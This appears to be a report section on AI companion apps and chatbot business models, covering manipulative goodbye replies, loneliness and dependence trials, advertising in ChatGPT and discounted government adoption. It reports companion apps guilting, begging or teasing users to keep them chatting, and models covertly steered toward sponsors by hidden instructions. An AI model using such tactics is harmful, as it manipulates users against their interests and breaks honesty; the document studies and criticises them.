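De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps reply when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people judged whether each reply was manipulative.

Five of the apps replied manipulatively in 37.4% of cases on average, with rates of 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, never did. It promotes mental wellness and is run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Its result shows that a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them. The other five companies may not have planned the behaviour, because a model that has learned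 from romantic fiction, or that plays a possessive character, could produce such lines without anyone asking for them. Even so, a company that measures session length would have little reason to remove them.

To test whether the replies keep people talking, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

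| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

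All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer, but not because people enjoyed them. The hint worked through curiosity, and the others mostly through anger or politeness. Three-quarters of the people who wrote back repeated that they were leaving. When the companion said it was afraid of being left alone, one participant reassured it that it had been "more than enough".

The hint kept people talking longest and did not make them more inclined to quit, although they recognised it as manipulative. This counts against the view that customers will punish bad behaviour. An A/B test would probably lead a developer to drop the arm-grabbing and keep the hint. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a deep bond.

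The abstract's figure of "up to 14×" more engagement after such replies is large partly because hardly anyone wrote again after a polite farewell. People stayed less than a minute and a half longer, and the participants were paid and new to the companion, rather than people who had talked to it for months. In real data from three chatbots, people said goodbye in only 12–23% of conversations. However, they did so in more than half of the longest conversations on some chatbots, so the tactic would mostly reach the heaviest users. It is a dark pattern, meaning a design that steers users into choices they would not make if well informed and unhurried.

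### A month with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, ran the best-known trial of emotional dependence on a general chatbot. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). Participants reported their loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

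By the end of a month-long trial, people who had spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialised less, depended on the chatbot more and used it more compulsively. These links held after the researchers adjusted for people's scores at the start. But the researchers assigned the type of chatbot and let people choose how long to continue after five minutes, so the trial can't show that the extra time caused the problems.

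For a given amount of daily use, people assigned to either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text, which doesn't fit the idea that a more human chatbot is always worse. These advantages shrank or disappeared among heavy users, particularly with the neutral voice. The comparison is also imperfect because the voices made people talk for longer. Adjusting for time therefore compares a typical voice user with an unusually keen text user, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

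Discussing personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than choosing their own topics did. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence. A company that monitored only romantic or confessional conversations could therefore miss some of the people most at risk.

Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socialising. The trial had no group that didn't use chatbots, so the season may explain both changes. Dependence was low at the start, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the trial is better evidence about ordinary users than about the small number who become heavily dependent on a chatbot.

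### Wanting a chatbot without benefiting from it

The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives stronger evidence that design affects attachment, because it set the model's warmth directly. The warm versions made people want AI companionship more without improving their health. They also left people sadder when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points on a 100-point scale, and slightly more reliant on the model, by 3 points. People usually feel better understood as a healthy friendship grows, but participants in the trial felt less understood over time, by an average of 1.7 points a week, and the decline was faster with the warm versions.

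At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had used a model only once. People were not randomly assigned to these two groups, but because saying goodbye took extra time, it is better evidence of attachment than a survey answer alone.

Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the unaltered test model and 1 is the warmest version. The warmest version put some people off, perhaps because it claimed human experiences it couldn't have had. The median commercial model released in 2025 scored 0.28, and the average was rising each year. Developers who choose the most appealing versions could unintentionally move towards the level of warmth that creates the most attachment.

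People assigned to discuss their emotions relied on the model more than people assigned to discuss politics, by 9 points, and ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. Their emotional health was no worse than that of people who had used a model only once, so the emotional conversations may have been more a missed opportunity than a direct harm. Wanting the AI more while liking it less was most common when warmth and emotional topics were combined. For every 11 people given both instead of neither, an estimated one more developed this pattern.

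### Evidence that companions relieve loneliness

The strongest evidence in favour of AI companions comes from experiments by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues. In one, people spent 15 minutes either talking to a companion, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness scores fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the companion and from 38.4 to 31.3 with the stranger. They rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among people who did nothing, and YouTube made no clear difference. People also expected the companion to help less than it did.

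The groups were small, with 54 people using the companion and 46 talking to a stranger. The researchers excluded half of their original participants, mostly for misunderstanding a confusing question, but the results held when they included these people. In a larger experiment, a companion reduced loneliness on each day of a week, mainly, it seems, because people felt heard. But De Freitas acknowledges in the 2026 paper that the relief did not build up from one day to the next.

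For a few people the benefit may be far greater. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Nobody can tell what would have happened to them without it, but policymakers who wanted to remove companions altogether would have to take such people seriously.

Longer trials have been less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one in which 296 new university students each spent two weeks either texting a fellow student, talking to a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted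 a student. De Freitas objects that the student pairs had met briefly in person first and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

De Freitas also summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion, which is a reason not to assume that companions are inherently addictive.

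An AI companion can make a user's bad evening better without making them less lonely by the end of the month. This is commercially attractive because users have a reason to return when the relief wears off, and a companion that helped them make friends might lose them as customers.

### Why heavy users are often lonelier

If heavy users of chatbots are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or they may have turned to it because they already were. Something else, such as a divorce, may have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use. Suppose only lonely people use a chatbot, and it lowers each user's loneliness score from 60 to 55, while everyone else's score stays at 30. A survey would find users 25 points lonelier than non-users, even though the chatbot had helped every one of them.

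Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for 12 months in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, which let them see which change came first. People who turned to chatbots more for company later felt more isolated, based on a single question about loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, only the opposite link was clear, with less connected people later turning to chatbots more. Loneliness and using chatbots for company may well reinforce each other.

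*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed heavily involved with their chatbots had slightly lower well-being, which was linked to spending less time with others in person. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends first and then talked to chatbots more. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants were also missing from the second survey.

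Random assignment solves the problem if researchers randomize the thing they want to study. They can measure the effect of a chatbot's design by assigning people different versions, and the effect of using a chatbot at all by assigning people to use one or not. Researchers can't easily force people to use a chatbot for hours, but they can randomly offer some users a daily limit. If the offer cut use by 10 minutes a day and loneliness by half a point, the estimated effect of each daily minute of use would be 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05 points of loneliness. This estimate applies only to people who use the chatbot less because of the offer, and it assumes that the offer affects loneliness only by reducing use.

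In the most informative new trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 regular ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, while software blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also reported seeing more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a further survey.

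About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so romance and companionship can't explain much of the result. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked ChatGPT. A chatbot can therefore reduce contact between people by being useful, even if it isn't designed to encourage attachment. Reported working time did not change.

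The effect did not depend on how many minutes a day people used AI, but it was larger for people whose accounts were older. If that result holds up, a limit on daily minutes would miss much of the problem. The effect is small, though, and giving up AI did not clearly improve mood or general well-being. Participants also knew which group they were in, so those who expected a break to help may have answered accordingly.

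### Replika and Character.AI

Replika's maker, Luka, found in 2023 that it is hard to withdraw an intimate feature after selling it. That February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Within days, Luka removed erotic role-play, which had been part of its paid subscription. Many users reacted as if someone had died. De Freitas describes an analysis of Reddit posts that found more sadness and more signs of poor mental health after the change. The reaction was stronger than when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.

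In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February. This relieved some distressed users and protected the company's revenue from existing subscribers. New users did not get the old version, so Luka at least stopped creating the same attachment in more people. But the removal had already done harm, and users' attachments don't end as soon as a company changes a setting. Two years later, De Freitas and colleagues tested how Replika responded to goodbyes and found that nearly a third of its responses still pressed users to stay.

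A 2025 Common Sense Media survey, cited by De Freitas, found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and 13% did so daily. A third had chosen to discuss something serious with an AI instead of a person. Character.AI was popular with teenagers, and after bereaved parents sued, it gave under-18s a separate, more restricted model and began to notify users who had been chatting for an hour. With these changes, the company tried to make the service safer for teenagers while still letting them use it.

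In October 2025 the company went much further and announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit in stages. This gave attached teenagers some time to adjust, which Replika's users did not get. Teenagers could still use the characters to make things such as videos and stories.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s is the clearest case of a companion company giving up engagement for safety, since open-ended chat was its main product. The company said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, which limited the loss. It was also facing lawsuits and pressure from regulators, so it is unclear whether it would have acted on the evidence alone. The ban works only if the company can tell who is under 18, and it does not protect lonely adults.

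### OpenAI's plan for erotic conversation

In October 2025, the same month as Turley's Code Orange, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults who had verified their age. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). His argument has force, because adults can legally read erotic novels and a company that refuses to write erotica for them is imposing its own taste. But unlike a novel, a chatbot can reply to its users and remember them, and its developer can earn more when they grow attached to it.

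OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's "adult mode" twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The critics feared that it would encourage unhealthy attachment and expose children to sexual material, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding.

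OpenAI also said it was concentrating on other products, the reason it had just given for closing its video app Sora, according to TechSpot. In March 2026, it therefore had both commercial and safety reasons not to launch. Investors can worry about a scandal as well as lost growth, and a company preparing to sell shares to the public has to consider both. By September, OpenAI had still not set a launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

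## Advertising in chatbots

A chatbot developer that sells subscriptions has one customer in each conversation, the user. Advertising adds a second customer, who may want something different. For example, a woman might ask a chatbot which running shoes would suit her bad knee. She wants a comfortable pair at a fair price, while a shoe company wants her to buy its shoes and will pay the developer for the chance to persuade her. All three benefit if those shoes suit her knee, but the developer still earns money from helping to sell them to her if they don't.

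When a shoe company pays to advertise in a chatbot, a user who asks for shoe recommendations faces three risks. The chatbot might recommend the company's shoes over better ones. The developer might use what she has said about her knee, her weight or her divorce to choose which ads she sees. It might also try to keep her talking so that it can show her more ads. These risks need different remedies. For example, placing a labelled ad below an unbiased answer avoids the first risk, but the developer may still have used years of private conversations to choose the ad.

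### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI started showing ads on 9 February 2026 to logged-in American adults on its Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that people on more expensive plans see no ads, and that people on the Free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day. During the test, OpenAI didn't show ads to anyone who said they were under 18 or who its software predicted was under 18. It also kept ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. By May, American advertisers could reach people who had not logged in, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’: OpenAI offers ChatGPT ads to new markets*. These visitors' ages are harder to judge because they have no account history.

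OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and how the user has reacted to earlier ads. Someone asking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, a custom language model uses several messages to infer what the user wants and runs an auction among advertisers. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* points out that this gives OpenAI more information than a search engine gets from a few keywords. When a conversation has nothing to do with shopping, a chatbot company can instead use data from advertisers about people's behaviour elsewhere.

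OpenAI calls its ad auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In the standard version of such an auction, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by a relevance rating, and the winner pays just enough to keep its place. Suppose a shoe shop bids $3 a click with a relevance of 0.8, and a sports drink company bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4. The shop wins by 2.4 to 2.0 and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50 a click. The rating gives users some protection from irrelevant ads with high bids, but the drink company could still win by bidding more than $6.

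Advertisers can also place a small piece of code, called a pixel, on their websites, which sends OpenAI data on what people do after clicking an ad. OpenAI can then aim ads at people who are likely to buy, as well as those likely to click.

### From a test to a $3 billion business

In 2024, Sam Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, 2026). He paused all work on ads in December 2025, according to PPC Land, but OpenAI announced its advertising plans six weeks later. Early advertisers had to commit at least $200,000 and paid $60 per thousand views.

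By late March the business was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. The rate reached $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers grew from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, when ads were available in 83 countries. In early December Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that the annual rate had risen from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the higher figure may reflect a seasonal peak.

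Even $3 billion a year from advertising is only about 6% of OpenAI's annualised November revenue. It comes to less than $3 a year for each of the more than one billion people who use ChatGPT without paying, while a Go subscriber pays $96. At $4 a click, OpenAI would need 750 million clicks a year to earn that much, or less than one per free user. It could therefore show far more ads than it does now, and its need to grow quickly gives it good reason to try.

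### What OpenAI promises

Before launching ads, OpenAI published five principles for them in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). One is that ads support the company's mission of making AI benefit everyone, which is too vague to test. The other four are more specific, but outsiders can check only parts of them.

| Promise | What outsiders can check | What only OpenAI's records would show |
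|---|---|---|
| Ads do not influence answers, and are separate and labelled | The labels, and any large bias towards advertisers | Whether ad revenue affects training or the choice of which version to release |
| Advertisers never see conversations or buy users' data | What advertisers receive in their reports | Who else has access to the data, and for what purpose |
| Users can turn off personalisation and clear their ad data | Whether the settings exist and the ads change | Whether OpenAI stops using the data |
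| OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT | Very little | Staff targets and the results of A/B tests |

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objects that users have no way to audit whether OpenAI has tuned answers to favour certain products. This is true of individual users, who see one answer at a time, but researchers could compare many answers. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a company's shoes in 20% of relevant answers before the company starts advertising, and 30% afterwards. Researchers would need about 290 answers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the share rose only to 22%, they would need about 6,500 from each period. They would also have to rule out other explanations, such as an improvement in the shoes or a new version of the model, perhaps by tracking similar companies that didn't advertise.

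OpenAI made its promise about time spent in January, but when it restated its principles at launch in February, the paragraph on long-term value described how ads could help people discover products and didn't mention time. This doesn't prove that OpenAI abandoned the promise. Even if OpenAI keeps it, the company can still pursue other kinds of engagement. For example, Nick Turley set a goal for daily active users in October 2025, which depends on how often people return rather than how long they stay.

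In the same January principle, OpenAI promised to put "user trust and user experience over revenue". Greg Brockman's memo of December 2026 made expected future revenue the company's main yardstick. The promise and the yardstick are compatible if losing users' trust would cost OpenAI more revenue in the long run than it brought in, but staff who plan most projects around six months may act before they can tell whether it would.

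### Whether users would notice a biased answer

Jiang and colleagues showed that a company could bias a chatbot's answers with a short hidden instruction. One OpenAI model almost always resisted, which is mildly reassuring about ChatGPT, but its resistance to instructions from other businesses doesn't show how it would behave if OpenAI itself trained it to favour sponsors.

The other models steered the airline customer towards a voucher with advice that looked personal and considerate, so the customer would have had trouble spotting the bias. To notice it, the customer would have had to compare the advice with the answer the same model gave without the instruction.

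Cheng and colleagues found that people often mistake flattery for impartiality, and De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulation can work even on people who recognise it. Neither team studied sponsors, but both results give reason to doubt that users' suspicion would deter developers from misleading them.

Answers could also become biased without anyone asking for it. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of ChatGPT without sponsored recommendations. One gives a full comparison of running shoes, and the other gives a vaguer answer that makes people more likely to click the ad below it. If the team choosing between them counts ad revenue, the vaguer version has an advantage. OpenAI promises to optimise answers for what is most helpful, which would rule this out, but only its release records could confirm that it keeps this promise.

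### Private conversations

Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how it built and priced its models, resigned on the day ads began. She explained why in a New York Times essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). She doesn't consider ads unethical, and accepts that they can be an important source of revenue for an expensive technology. But she objects that people have told ChatGPT about "their medical fears, their relationship problems and their beliefs about God" (quoted in Futurism), and that ads based on those conversations could manipulate them.

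ChatGPT had been available for more than three years before it carried ads, so people who talked to it about their marriages had no particular reason to think those conversations might later be used to sell them something. This could happen even if OpenAI never shows the conversations to advertisers, because its own software can use past chats to choose which ads a person sees.

The ban on ads near sensitive topics gives partial protection. It controls where an ad can appear, but OpenAI did not say in either of its first two announcements whether a conversation about insomnia can influence the ad shown next to a recipe the next day. Sensitive facts also come up in conversations about other topics. For example, someone planning a cheap holiday may mention that they have just lost their job.

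Software that predicts purchases could exploit a weakness in users that nobody at the company has noticed. If some people buy expensive skin cream after arguing with their partners, the software may learn to show them the cream at that moment. It could learn this from enough examples of conversations and sales, without a rule about arguments. OpenAI says it has safeguards against narrow targeting, but outsiders can't tell whether those safeguards would catch a pattern like this.

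Hitzig doesn't trust OpenAI, her former employer, to keep its promises, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* adds that those promises aren't binding and that she wants guaranteed protections. This part of her argument holds even if everyone at OpenAI is acting in good faith now, because people will keep adding to the archive for years, and a future management under more financial pressure could change the rules for all of it.

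### Pressure to prolong use

Advertising can turn a long conversation from a cost into a source of profit. If a reply costs half a cent to produce, each extra message from a subscriber on a flat fee costs the developer half a cent. An ad at the launch price of $60 per thousand views brings in 6 cents, so a reply with an ad makes a profit of 5.5 cents. If more than one reply in twelve carries an ad, the developer profits on average from each extra message.

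The incentive to prolong conversations is weaker when advertisers pay for clicks. A person who talks about their childhood for three hours without clicking an ad earns the developer nothing from advertising, while someone who asks for a good dishwasher and clicks at once may earn it several dollars. OpenAI says most campaigns are now priced per click or aimed at outcomes such as sales. It therefore has less reason to prolong conversations than it did in February, but more reason to bring people back when they are ready to spend money and to turn other conversations towards shopping.

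### Anthropic's case against ads

In February 2026, shortly before ChatGPT's ads began, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of them. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant with nothing to sell would explore causes such as stress, habits or a noisy bedroom. An assistant that earns money from ads would also consider whether the conversation is a chance to make a sale. Helping the user and making a sale often lead to the same advice, but the user can't tell when they don't.

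Anthropic thinks that even separate, labelled ads would do harm, because they would reward the company for getting people to spend more time with Claude and return more often, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. The company also argues that developers don't yet understand well how the goals they give a model affect its behaviour, so adding a commercial goal could have unintended effects. Meta's experience with heart reactions supports this point, since nobody there intended to make a chatbot say goodbye too often.

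Its most testable argument is that ads tend to spread once a company depends on the revenue. OpenAI's first six months of ads fit this prediction fairly well. In February it showed ads to logged-in users in one country and gave advertisers only totals such as views and clicks. By the end of August it had added logged-out users, dozens of countries, purchase tracking and "custom audiences", which help advertisers reach particular groups of customers. It was also planning "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users inside ChatGPT. However, OpenAI repeatedly said that ads would stay separate from answers. The expansion so far has affected who sees ads and how OpenAI chooses them, so it supports Hitzig's worry about targeting more than the fear of biased answers.

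Anthropic can afford to keep ads out of Claude more easily than OpenAI could keep them out of ChatGPT, because it earns most of its revenue from businesses. It also used the promise as marketing. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* describes its Super Bowl campaign, which had the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." A commercial motive doesn't make Anthropic's argument against ads wrong, and such a public boast is awkward to take back. But Anthropic has not ruled out changing its policy, and has said only that it would be open about its reasons.

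### People who cannot pay

The best argument for ads is that without them, many people would have a worse chatbot or none. OpenAI says that ads pay for higher usage limits and better models for people who would otherwise go without. A $20 monthly subscription that an American lawyer can easily afford is a large expense for a student in Lagos. If a chatbot helps that student learn chemistry, seeing a labelled ad for a phone contract seems a minor drawback. She may also find some ads useful, and a small business with a good product may reach customers who would otherwise never have heard of it.

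Anthropic points to ways of widening access without advertising, including discounts for non-profits, training for teachers in more than 60 countries and perhaps cheaper subscriptions in some regions. These may help many people, but Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's consumer audience, and it is unclear whether a company could serve a billion people this way.

Ads also fund access unevenly. Advertisers usually pay most to reach people with money to spend, so the student in Lagos will bring in much less than an American on the same plan. OpenAI can use revenue from the American's ads to pay for her replies, but it has to choose to. The access argument also justifies only as much advertising as the free service needs. If ads matched to the current question would raise enough money, the argument doesn't justify using intimate conversations for targeting. Hitzig could therefore accept the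 whole argument and still object to OpenAI's use of past chats.

### When showing fewer ads is more profitable

A company may limit ads out of self-interest, because users who dislike them leave. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) model this choice mathematically in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*. In their model, each time someone without a subscription asks a question, the developer decides whether to include an ad with the answer. The user then either reads the answer or goes elsewhere. Ads earn money immediately but make users less likely to stay and eventually subscribe.

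The developer makes the most money by showing an ad whenever

*P* × *R* > *β* × (*F* − *A*)

*P* is the chance that the user reads an answer with an ad, and *R* is what the ad earns if they do. *F* is the developer's expected future revenue from that user after an ad-free answer, and *A* is the same figure after an answer with an ad. *β* is the discount factor for future revenue, a number below 1.

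Suppose an ad earns 5 cents if the user reads the answer, which happens 80% of the time, so it brings in 4 cents on average. Suppose also that a user who stays is worth $10 in future revenue. If the ad lowers the chance of their staying by 0.5 percentage points, it costs the developer 5 cents later. With *β* = 0.95, that is worth 4.75 cents today, so the developer earns more without the ad. If the ad lowers the chance by only 0.3 points, the cost today is 2.85 cents, and the developer earns more by showing it.

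The rule favours ad-free answers for people who strongly dislike ads and for questions where a good answer is likely to impress. It favours ads where advertisers pay well, as they might for a question about mortgages. People close to subscribing should see fewer ads when the subscription costs more, since one good answer might win them over. Zhang and colleagues also assume that seeing many ads makes people more willing to pay to avoid them, which gives a developer some reason to make its free version annoying.

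In a simulation of 500 users over 20 rounds, a developer that always showed ads earned more at first, but lost users and gained fewer subscribers. One that never showed ads kept the most users and gained the most subscribers, but gave up the most early revenue. The most profitable policy mixed the two. Switching to ad-free answers later did not reverse the losses from showing too many ads early on.

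Zhang and colleagues also find that stronger competition leads to fewer ads, because users can leave more easily. This result depends on the assumption that competition makes ad-free answers relatively more valuable in the long run. But competition could have the opposite effect, because a developer has less to lose by showing ads now if the user will probably switch to a better rival next month anyway.

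The model also assumes that someone who leaves never returns and someone who subscribes never cancels, although the researchers say their main arguments hold if subscribers can cancel. The developer always answers, whether or not ads cover the cost, so the model can't show whether a free service would survive without ads. Users ask the same kinds of question however the developer treats them, so the developer can't profit by prolonging conversations. The model also leaves out biased answers and intrusive targeting.

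The rule maximises the developer's profit, which may not be best for the user. The most profitable choice is also best for the user when a harmful ad would drive away enough people to cost more than it earns, or when a useful ad earns more than it costs. Their interests conflict when an ad harms people who don't leave, because they don't notice the harm or have no better alternative.

A hypothetical developer has two ads that each earn it 4 cents. One is a flashing banner that causes 3 cents' worth of annoyance and drives away enough users to cost the developer 5 cents. The other is a subtle, personalised suggestion that leads people to overpay by an average of 10 cents, but nobody leaves because they never find out. The developer drops the banner and keeps the suggestion, although the suggestion does over three times as much harm. The risk of losing users discourages developers from running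 ads that people can see and resent, but not from using hidden bias or clever targeting.

If a developer would close its free service without ad revenue, ads can leave users better off than they would be with no service. A free answer worth 50 cents to a user is still worth having if the ad does 10 cents of harm. But users can be worse off than they would be if the same service had fairer ads.

### What other companies do

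Competition restrains advertising only if users can switch to a chatbot without ads, but most of the large companies have moved towards ads. Zhang and colleagues note that Google has built ads into its AI products. Microsoft had them in its chatbot, Copilot, well before OpenAI did. Google and Microsoft already had advertisers and sales staff from their search engines.

In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram, though it said it would leave out topics such as health, religion and politics. Using conversations this way gives Meta a reason to encourage people to reveal more about themselves to the chatbot, even if it never sells ads there.

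In August 2025, Elon Musk proposed letting companies pay to appear in the suggestions of Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. He reasoned that someone trying to solve a problem would welcome an ad for the solution. That may be true when the advertised product is the best one, but the proposal would put paid content much closer to the answer itself than OpenAI's ads at the bottom of the screen.

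Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of ads gives people who dislike them an alternative to ChatGPT. But someone who switches loses their chat history and, on the free plan, may get fewer messages. If more competing chatbots carried ads, OpenAI would risk losing fewer users over its own.

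## Pursuing adoption across whole populations

A person who leaves ChatGPT because of its ads loses their chat history, but a government department that leaves also has to retrain its staff, rewrite its guidance and rebuild any software that depends on the chatbot. The first developer to supply a school system or civil service is therefore hard to replace, and AI companies now offer steep discounts to be first.

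### Why developers want everyone

To sell more flat-fee subscriptions, a developer has to reach people who don't yet have one. In OpenAI's data for June 2026, ChatGPT's fastest relative growth over three years was in Africa and Asia, and women now seem to account for most of its use, judging by users' first names. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 send a growing share of messages in nearly every country, and that their share rose by more than ten percentage points in a year in France and Czechia.

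New users also form habits. Allcott and colleagues found that part of each day's phone use comes from earlier use. The same may be true of chatbots, so a teenager who learns to write essays with one company's chatbot may keep using it at university and then at work, partly out of habit. ChatGPT is only four years old, so nobody knows how long such habits last.

Developers also have reason to seek new groups of users for their data. A million more English conversations about recipes would teach a model little, but the first million in Burmese could improve it a good deal, which would also benefit Burmese speakers. This motive explains offers to consumers better than offers to governments, because OpenAI doesn't by default train its models on conversations from its business and government plans.

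Institutions are valuable customers because they are slow to change suppliers. Suppose moving to a rival would cost an agency $200 per worker in training and lost time. Over a three-year contract, its current supplier could charge up to $5.56 more per worker each month ($200 ÷ 36) before the agency would save money by leaving. A first-year discount can be a cheap way to become that supplier.

Wide adoption may also give developers political influence. A minister whose staff use ChatGPT every day has more to lose from a rule that disrupts it, and so do voters who rely on it. This is a plausible motive for developers to pursue adoption, but there is little direct evidence of how much influence it gives them.

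### Free subscriptions for a country

In May 2026, Malta made the broadest national offer. Anyone in the country who completes an online AI course can get a free year of ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Thian's *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access*. The University of Malta wrote the course, which covers what AI can and can't do. NDTV's *Free ChatGPT Plus For Everyone* puts the population at about 574,250 and reports that the ChatGPT offer is open to residents aged 14 and over and to Maltese citizens abroad.

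A year of Plus costs $240 at the American price of $20 a month. If 200,000 people took it and one in ten paid for it afterwards, OpenAI would earn $4.8 million a year from them. That is a trivial amount for OpenAI, so Malta probably matters more as an example to show other governments. South Korea has since started testing free AI for its public, according to TechRadar's *Other governments will be watching this closely*.

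OpenAI said of the Maltese deal that it was "turning intelligence into a global utility", like electricity, TechRadar's *OpenAI is giving everyone in this country free access to ChatGPT Plus* reports. The comparison supports wide access but also suggests obligations. Governments usually regulate electricity companies' prices and safety, and appliances work the same after a customer switches supplier, whereas a person who switches chatbot may have to start again. Malta's offer is good in this respect because people choose between two products and learn something about AI before they get either.

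### Governments as customers

In September 2026 OpenAI agreed to waive the licence fee for American federal agencies, normally $15 per user a month, and to halve the price of usage. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* says that state, local and tribal governments can get the same terms. An agency with 10,000 users would save $1.8 million a year in licence fees, but would have to pay that amount if the fee resumed when the agreement ended.

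Without the fee, OpenAI earns money from these agencies only when their staff use its products. If half price still covers the cost of computing, the company has a reason to encourage heavy use as well as wide use, and each agency has to check whether the extra use is worth paying for.

California signed up for discounted ChatGPT on 4 December. *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the state's agencies and local governments pay no monthly fee per user, get 50% off usage and make no minimum commitment. Anthropic had already sold Claude to the state at half price in the summer, and it offers American governments in general a 40% discount. California can leave more easily because it has no minimum commitment and can turn to a rival. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants* says that residents could get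 quicker decisions on their applications and easier access to information about public programmes. It gives an encouraging example from Minnesota, where linguists use ChatGPT to draft translations and then check them, which has cut work that took weeks to under 48 hours.

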